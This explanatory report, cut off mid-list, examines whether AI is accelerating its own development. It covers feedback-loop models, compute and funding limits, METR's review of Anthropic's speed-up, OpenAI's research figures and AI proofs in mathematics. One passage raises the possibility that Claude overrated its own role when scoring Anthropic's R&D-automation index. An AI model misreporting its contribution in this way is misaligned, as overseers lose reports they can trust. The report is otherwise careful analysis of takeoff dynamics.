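The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way, for reasons that don't depend on AI lacking any one skill. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to argue that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace as ideas get harder to find. In that case, AI could contribute more every year without progress getting faster.

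The gap is much smaller on Cunningham and colleagues' own figures, which put the gain at 9 per cent per point against a threshold of 15. But replacing the fourfold uplift with the twofold uplift at the top of METR's range, and also applying Kwa's rule for the weight of labour, lowers the gain to about 2.4 per cent per point. The loop would then have to be about six times stronger to reach the threshold, which is within Naam's range.

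Naam also saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September 2026. In October, METR assessed Anthropic and found progress about twice as fast as before, which weakens that point. Naam acknowledges he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

The best reply to his calculation is that the strength of the loop can change abruptly while AI does only part of the work. On the same assumptions, and if AI does its share instantly, a gain of 2.4 per cent per point means that AI takes over about 4 per cent of the remaining human work with each point. To reach the threshold, it would have to take over about a quarter with each point. That is a large increase, but the remaining work may depend on a few skills that many tasks share. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that today's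 models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. A model that gained such an ability could take over many tasks at once. If the human share fell from 20 to 5 per cent over five points of the index, that alone would bring the loop roughly to the threshold while the share was falling.

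## How long a self-sustaining acceleration could last

If AI took over enough of the remaining research work, AI progress could start to accelerate itself. That acceleration would have to end eventually, since no computer can be infinitely fast. Whether it would count as an open-ended takeoff depends on how many doublings come first. If it ended early, slower feedback loops through chips and money could still drive further progress.

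### Growth that outpaces every exponential

In the growth equation, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date if r is above 1. Ord calls this singular growth and shows that it depends on the form of the equation. Growth can be faster than any exponential and still remain finite at every date.

Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level. The monthly growth rate has no upper limit, but capability is still finite in every month. An observer who saw only the first three months could easily mistake this for singular growth, in which capability would become infinite within a finite time.

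The growth equation almost rules out this middle case because it treats feedback as continuous, with each discovery immediately speeding up all research. Real feedback comes in steps. Ord compares it to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. In AI, each step requires a company to find a better method, train a model with it and put that model to work, which can take months. The time this cycle takes is the generation time.

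Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times, added up over infinitely many steps, have a finite sum.
2. The gains from those steps add up to more than any finite level.

The first condition, which lets infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Suppose the nth generation takes 12/n months, so the first takes 12, the second 6, the third 4, and the fourth 3. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, and only 30 generations fit into the first four years. Capability is therefore finite after four years, however large the gain in each generation. If each generation instead took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain in each would produce singular growth.

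Growth cannot become singular if the generation time stays fixed, even if the doubling time keeps falling. For example, if a company released one model a year, and successive models were 2, 4 and 16 times as capable as the one before, the doubling time would fall from 12 months to 6 and then 3, but the generation time would still be a year. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

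Some measures could also reach infinity without AI becoming unlimited in any interesting sense. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks an AI can complete, is somewhat similar. An AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of tasks in the test perfectly, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

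### Solomonoff's example

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple model of singular growth, which Ord retells. In the model, AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on the faster computers and work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years and speed doubles at every step, so both of Ord's conditions hold, and the model's computers are infinitely fast at the end of those four years.

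Solomonoff's example requires every part of the process to keep speeding up, including the manufacture of the new chips. The eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours. If some part of the process has a minimum duration, there is no singularity. In the following table, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, until the doubling time reaches a minimum and stays there.

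| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings after 4 years | Doublings after 10 years | Time to 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Unlimited | Unlimited | Under 4 years |
| 1 month | 6 | 78 | 5.1 years |
| 3 months | 5 | 29 | 7.8 years |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | 12 years |
| 1 year | 3 | 9 | 21 years |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 2 | 5 | 40 years |

If the minimum generation time is three months, acceleration stops before the end of the fourth year. Progress then continues at a steady exponential rate, eight times faster than at the start. Twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold gain, take less than eight years instead of 40. If the minimum is a year, the same gain takes 21 years. A minimum generation time therefore rules out singular growth but can still allow an enormous change within a few years.

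Growth after the minimum stays exponential only if each step still multiplies capability by the same factor. If each step added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible, and expects the curve to flatten later as AI approaches some upper limit.

### What sets the minimum generation time

The feedback loops in AI research vary in length. In Ord's examples, an AI can redesign the tools and prompts around it in seconds, but developing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI that kept redesigning its tools while the underlying model stayed the same would probably run out of improvements quickly, so a long acceleration also depends on the slower loops.

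For software, the main delays are experiments and the training of each new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training slows progress, starting with runs of about three months. A company can shorten its runs by giving up some capability. If a new method doubles efficiency, the company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time.

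Forethought roughly estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double five times before the pace of software progress doubled. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle would also require halving the training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Retraining therefore makes acceleration take about 20 per cent longer but does not prevent it. The delay is proportionally larger in extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means it takes two doublings instead of one.

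This estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden change, in which AI takes over all research while training still takes 100 or 30 days. Half the computing power goes to research and half to retraining. The table gives the number of months until the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
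|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that a software takeoff is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take three months when it begins. A takeoff that fast would be much more plausible if companies had already cut their training runs to a month or less.

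The model can reach infinity in a finite time only because it treats training as continuous. Each improvement takes effect without waiting for a training run to finish, so there is no minimum generation time. If training happens in separate runs, Ord's theorem rules out this result unless the length of the runs shrinks towards zero. The runs cannot keep getting shorter forever, because each halving of training time uses up a doubling of efficiency, and efficiency has limits.

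These estimates of the delay could be too low or too high. They assume that a company can keep all its chips busy during shorter training runs, and Forethought warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if it can't. But companies can also speed up finished models, or give them better tools, without training new ones. Even very fast AI researchers have to wait for test models to train, and Forethought's calculation does not separate out this delay.

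### How far software can improve

An acceleration also needs room for improvement. Ord lists several ceilings that AI could reach at different times. The best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible program on the same chips, and the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. AI could also stall earlier because the system that started the process lacked some ability it needed to go further.

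Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how far software could improve after AI can replace every researcher at an AI company. It starts from the human brain, which uses an estimated 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime. Forethought assumes that training the AI takes 10^28, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. Because both figures are uncertain, it widens the estimate to between 100-fold and a millionfold.

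The next step is to estimate how much more efficient learning could be than it is in humans:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study only of relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
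| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10^14. Forethought reduces the upper figure to 10^10, partly because some of these gains may overlap. Including the gains available before AI matches the brain's efficiency, the total is between 10^6 and 10^16, or about 20 to 53 doublings.

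Much of this is guesswork. The largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. Developers use this rule to balance a model's size against its training data. The brain has about 10^14 connections, so it would need about 2 × 10^15 pieces of data under this rule. Counting one piece a second, a person takes in only about 10^9 in 30 years. But the rule describes transformers, and brains may need a very different balance.

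Even the low end of the range is far above any gain on record. The higher estimate for language models between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. Forethought notes that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in efficiency. Better training data may also be harder to get than the table suggests. Forethought points out that companies now get high-quality data from human writing, human experts and human-built software. To go beyond the human level, AI would have to make better data than any that exists.

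### When acceleration ends before the limit

Progress would stop accelerating well before software reached its limit if returns to research (r) fell along the way. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. Acceleration ends when r drops below 1. The table below shows how many doublings come before that point, for limits within Forethought's range.

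| r at the start | Limit 20 doublings away | Limit 35 doublings away | Limit 50 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 2.4 | 12 | 20 | 29 |
| 3.6 | 14 | 25 | 36 |

If r starts at 2.4 and the limit is 35 doublings away, progress keeps accelerating until efficiency has risen a millionfold. One could reasonably call that an open-ended takeoff, even though the process has a definite end. So although a limit certainly exists, that is a weak argument against a takeoff.

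But Forethought's central estimate of r at the start is only 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It already allows for a fixed supply of chips. At 1.2, acceleration lasts for only a sixth of the distance to the limit. With Forethought's other central values, its equation implies that the pace of progress peaks less than a third above its level when AI took over the research. Most of the speed in such a scenario comes from the initial jump in AI labour rather than from self-sustaining acceleration.

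This result depends on how r falls, which nobody knows. If the limit were 35 doublings away and r stayed at 1.2 until software was within a factor of ten of that limit, progress would accelerate for about 32 doublings instead of six. Forethought considers this possible, but also thinks returns could fall sharply long before the limit because further improvements would require experiments too large for the available chips.

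### Chips and money

A fading software loop ends the acceleration only if the supply of chips stays fixed. AI could increase that supply in three ways. It could research chip design and manufacturing, so that each dollar buys more computing power. It could help build and run chip factories, so that they produce more chips. And it could earn money to buy more chips, which would train and run better AI.

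Davidson and colleagues combine feedback between fields of research, such as software and hardware, with feedback from the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. No single field has to meet this condition alone, so a model can rule out a software-only takeoff and still allow a slower one. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, and tasks that AI cannot yet do don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

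Past chip research was unusually productive, and Jones's figures for transistors imply an r of about 5. If AI did all chip research and its labour grew with the supply of computing power, the loop would easily pass the threshold. However, each cycle includes building new machines and factories, which takes time. If the first doubling took two years, as in Solomonoff's starting point, and later ones took at least one year each, ten years would bring at most nine doublings, compared with five at a constant two-year pace. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that loops other than software could take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for software.

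The revenue loop is already running, but its strength is hard to measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, has risen about tenfold a year. If better AI caused all of the revenue growth, each 1 per cent rise in effective compute raised revenue by about 0.48 per cent. If companies' stocks of training chips also grow in proportion to revenue, the loop through training compute has a strength of about 0.48. Adding this to a fading software loop with an r of 0.75 would bring the total above 1 and make progress accelerate.

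That figure is probably too high. Revenue also grows because more people learn about existing products, and AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment. More importantly, much of their revenue is money customers would otherwise have spent elsewhere. This can continue only until AI takes up as much of the economy's spending as customers and investors will allow.

Across the whole economy, the revenue loop depends on AI raising total output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If effective compute grew a thousandfold in that time, the loop would have a strength of about 0.001. The executives may have been thinking of AI as a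 tool for their existing staff. AI that could do most jobs would raise output much more, and the loop could then strengthen quickly.

### How long compute can keep growing

Investment accounts for most of the recent growth in computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.

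Spending cannot grow at that rate for long. If it started at 1 per cent of world output and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed world output in just over five years. Its growth would have to slow well before then unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP.

If spending on chips stopped growing and only their price improved, purchases of computing power would double about every 20 months instead of every six. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, even without growth in investment, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running today's AI at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years if the trend continues. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, but slower growth in computing power would also slow the experiments behind those improvements.

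Other limits could slow construction before the money runs out. Data centres need electricity, and many communities do not want them nearby. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion of projects over three years. If companies need more chips to keep improving their AI, such delays would also reduce the revenue that pays for the next round of construction.

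The physical limits are much further away. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, as Ord points out, but expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. Funding is likely to become a limit far sooner. If investment slows before AI can do most of the economy's work, the revenue loop will weaken, and any further acceleration will have to come mainly from better software and chips.

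## How much AI has sped up research inside AI companies

Measurements from inside AI companies are the most direct evidence of how much AI already contributes to its own development. In the most detailed outside assessment, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Most of the evidence remains secret.

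### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

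The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
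| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes mainly from assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Suppose a new model answers 95 per cent of a test correctly and the previous one answered 90 per cent. The new model has improved a little if the newly solved questions were only slightly harder than the rest, and a lot if they were much harder. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

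METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress.

All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR also based its overall judgment on evidence it could not publish, and the team was not unanimous.

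### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Faster progress could have other causes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed several when Claude Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend. One strong model could be a fluke, Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the index, or it could have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. A company cannot keep making increases of that size, so progress would slow again.

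METR used internal data on training compute to confidently rule out faster compute growth as the cause of the steeper trend. The unreleased models continued that trend, which made a one-off jump less likely. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos, and that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The data could also fit a combination of a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with both. This version also fitted well, and in it progress since Mythos is 1.63 times as fast as before.

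Other causes are harder to rule out. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so any comparison with that period would overstate the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

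Outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

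Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the withheld material. Both bear directly on whether a takeoff is possible, because outsiders could use the estimates to work out the return to research, r, and the details to judge how far a shortage of compute limits the speed-up. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that finding.

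The process also had some problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### How much labour uplift a doubled pace requires

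Researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of 1.7 if AI's help has made progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple way to convert between the two is to assume that the pace of progress equals labour uplift raised to some power below 1. If that power is 0.4, the uplift behind a 1.7-fold pace is 1.7^(1/0.4), or about 3.8. The value of 0.4 is only illustrative. Nobody has measured the exponent well, and the answer depends heavily on it:

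| Pace of progress | Uplift needed if the exponent is 0.55 | If it is 0.4 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.7 times | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 times | 3.5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 3 times | 7.4 | 16 | 39 |

The first column of uplifts uses the exponent in Kwa's rule. The table covers roughly the range of pace that METR would not find surprising, so the published evidence is compatible with uplifts from less than 2 to more than 10.

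Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reaches a high figure in three steps. The first separates the two sources of overall progress, software and training compute. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so software must account for the whole acceleration. Doubling the rate of overall progress therefore requires software to improve three times as fast as before if the two used to contribute equally, or two and a half times as fast if software used to contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration.

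In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in research, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9. The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the uplift has to be larger to maintain the same pace. Cotra tentatively puts the uplift for October 2026 at about 10, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten working days for each actual day.

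There is reason to doubt an effect this large. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that it used to rise by about 15. On Epoch AI's index, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. If AECI has the same scale and Anthropic's training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, software efficiency improved slightly more than twofold a year before October 2025 and about 19-fold a year since. The 19-fold rate is possible, but it is well above even Epoch AI's high estimate of 10-fold a year for the industry. Some of the rise in AECI may therefore reflect something other than efficiency, such as training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks.

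### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's public risk report for August 2026 described the speed-up of its research as significant but not yet twofold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

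In a companion to its main assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But it thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

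By early November, Anthropic had told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold is measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI's help, so Anthropic could be moving twice as fast as it did in a slow period without meeting it.

Anthropic has also measured how much of the work its AI does. Campbell (2026) reported the result in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One copy of Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated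 AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but worked fully autonomously on none of it. Claude supplied the ratings, so any tendency to overrate its own role would carry over into the index.

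If these shares correspond to the time the work would take without AI, they put loose limits on labour uplift. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, that alone would make research 1.35 times faster. Most of any large uplift would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together. If AI left 10 per cent of the work untouched, uplift could not exceed 10, however fast the rest became. An average uplift of 10 in October would therefore require AI to speed up almost all the work, including most of what was outside the collaborative share in August.

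The figures also don't account for how important each task is. METR understands that AI working on its own cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judged results and decided which systems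 to scale up.

OpenAI's second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published in November 2026, estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success varied greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed about 75 per cent of the time at writing code for running finished models.

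An agent's success rate doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research, because someone has to check its work and redo what it got wrong. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes 18 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, the person spends an average of 1 hour and 55 minutes on each task, so the work goes 1.6 times faster. The speed-up is 3.2 times at a success rate of 79 per cent and 1.2 times at 25 per cent. This calculation leaves out the value of partly finished work and of tasks that nobody would have attempted without an agent, both of which would raise the gain. But it shows how an agent can complete nearly half of its tasks and still leave researchers far short of a tenfold speed-up.

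In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam extrapolates from METR's time horizons that the best models in September should be able to complete tasks that take people 26.7 hours, with 80 per cent success. That is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal work. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

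Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15 per cent of real requests fail because the instructions are wrong or the idea doesn't work, an agent needs a 94 per cent success rate on the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. A few impossible tasks can shorten the measured task length a lot. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. Impossible tasks are a weaker explanation for that slower growth, unless they became more common. This supports METR's caution about extending its result beyond well-specified tasks.

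### How far to trust what researchers report

Company staff report much larger gains than these calculations suggest. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold uplift calculated from METR's result. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

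In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how much AI helps now. But the trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

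Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR (2026) revised the design of its productivity studies partly because developers now run several agents at once. If a developer starts four agents and works on something else while they run, it is unclear how many hours to record for each task.

In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, the median reported gain in speed was threefold, well above the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of work. Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown at about the time of the first estimate, but the two groups did different work, so the respondents may still be right. METR's own staff, who study this question, gave lower estimates than other respondents.

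Company surveys have had more basic flaws. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR reviewed the report and judged that the survey provided little evidence, because its sample was small, its answer options were coarse and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

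Estimates also depend on what people mean by a productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts a gain as fourfold only if the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this. Employees who report a fourfold gain may be thinking only of coding, or may be counting work that would not have been worth doing without AI.

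Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions of how much AI helps them, but it doesn't measure how valuable the output is. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa still finds that every standard model he tried implies an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, if the code is as good and as concise as before.

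Tests of the models themselves are also becoming less informative. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations have saturated, according to a blog post about the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models already solve nearly all the tasks, so further improvement barely changes the score. This fits Kinniment and colleagues' warning that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. Saturation makes an index such as AECI depend more on a few hard tests and on assumptions about their difficulty, so later estimates of acceleration could have even wider ranges than METR's.

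Given these problems, the twelvefold figure should carry little weight, and its agreement with Cotra's estimate may be a coincidence. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular labour uplift. Most published measurements fit a 1.3- to 2-fold speedup in progress on well-specified tasks, and the larger estimates rest mainly on self-reports or redacted material.

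### Whether a doubled pace can last

The growth equation can help somewhat to show whether the doubled pace is a bounded boost or the start of a self-sustaining process, because a one-off gain in labour doubles the pace only briefly. Suppose AI suddenly quadruples research labour and then improves no further. Suppose also that labour and experiment compute matter equally, that research effort would triple every year without AI, and that λ is 1. Software progress doubles at first, but this uses up easy ideas faster, so progress slows to 1.2 times its old pace after one year and 1.06 times after two.

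On these assumptions, labour uplift would have to grow ninefold a year to keep software progress at twice its old pace. Anthropic has sustained its faster pace on AECI for about a year, and METR thinks AI now accounts for more of the acceleration than it did in late 2025. Both suggest that AI's contribution has been growing.

That growth is not necessarily self-sustaining, because investors paid for the larger training runs that produced the better models and for the chips that let researchers run many more agents.

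Even the twelvefold figure from Slack, averaged over the past year, is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. If uplift had risen from 1 to 12 while AECI rose 29 points, research labour would have grown by about 9 per cent per AECI point. With labour and compute equally important, research effort would have grown by about 4 per cent per point, below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15 per cent. The most recent models may have contributed more than this average.

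A doubling also does not show how much a shortage of compute will limit later progress, because speed-ups with and without a ceiling are too similar at this stage to tell apart.

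## What results in mathematics and other fields say about AI research

Outsiders can check little of what AI companies report about their own research. Evidence from mathematics is easier to check, because companies publish the proofs their models find and a computer can verify many of them. In 2026, AI went from proving minor conjectures to solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI may make similar progress in AI research, but only if that field resembles mathematics in the ways that made this progress possible.

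### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

A result on the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. The equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that they can. The company had separate groups of AI agents look for a proof and a disproof, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another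 model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

People contributed to this result. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, staff gave the solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. Staff also passed useful ideas between groups. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the prize problem requires the force driving the fluid to stay smooth, and theirs did not. The agents found a way to keep it smooth.

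On 6 October, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that 63 per cent of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27 per cent were solved in special cases.

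One of the manuscripts was a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, certain zeros of a function lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver of the strip, and the new proof excluded them from a quarter of it. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

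Later that month, OpenAI released results on some of the best-known problems about algorithms. One determined the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. Two others solved what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, a standard method for planning under constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The second disproves a conjecture that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

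### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AI timelines partly because of such results. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes an argument that comes down to four steps:

1. AI went from struggling with school mathematics contests to solving famous open problems in about two years.
2. AI is especially good at well-scoped problems with answers that a computer or an expert can check.
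3. AI research consists largely of such problems.
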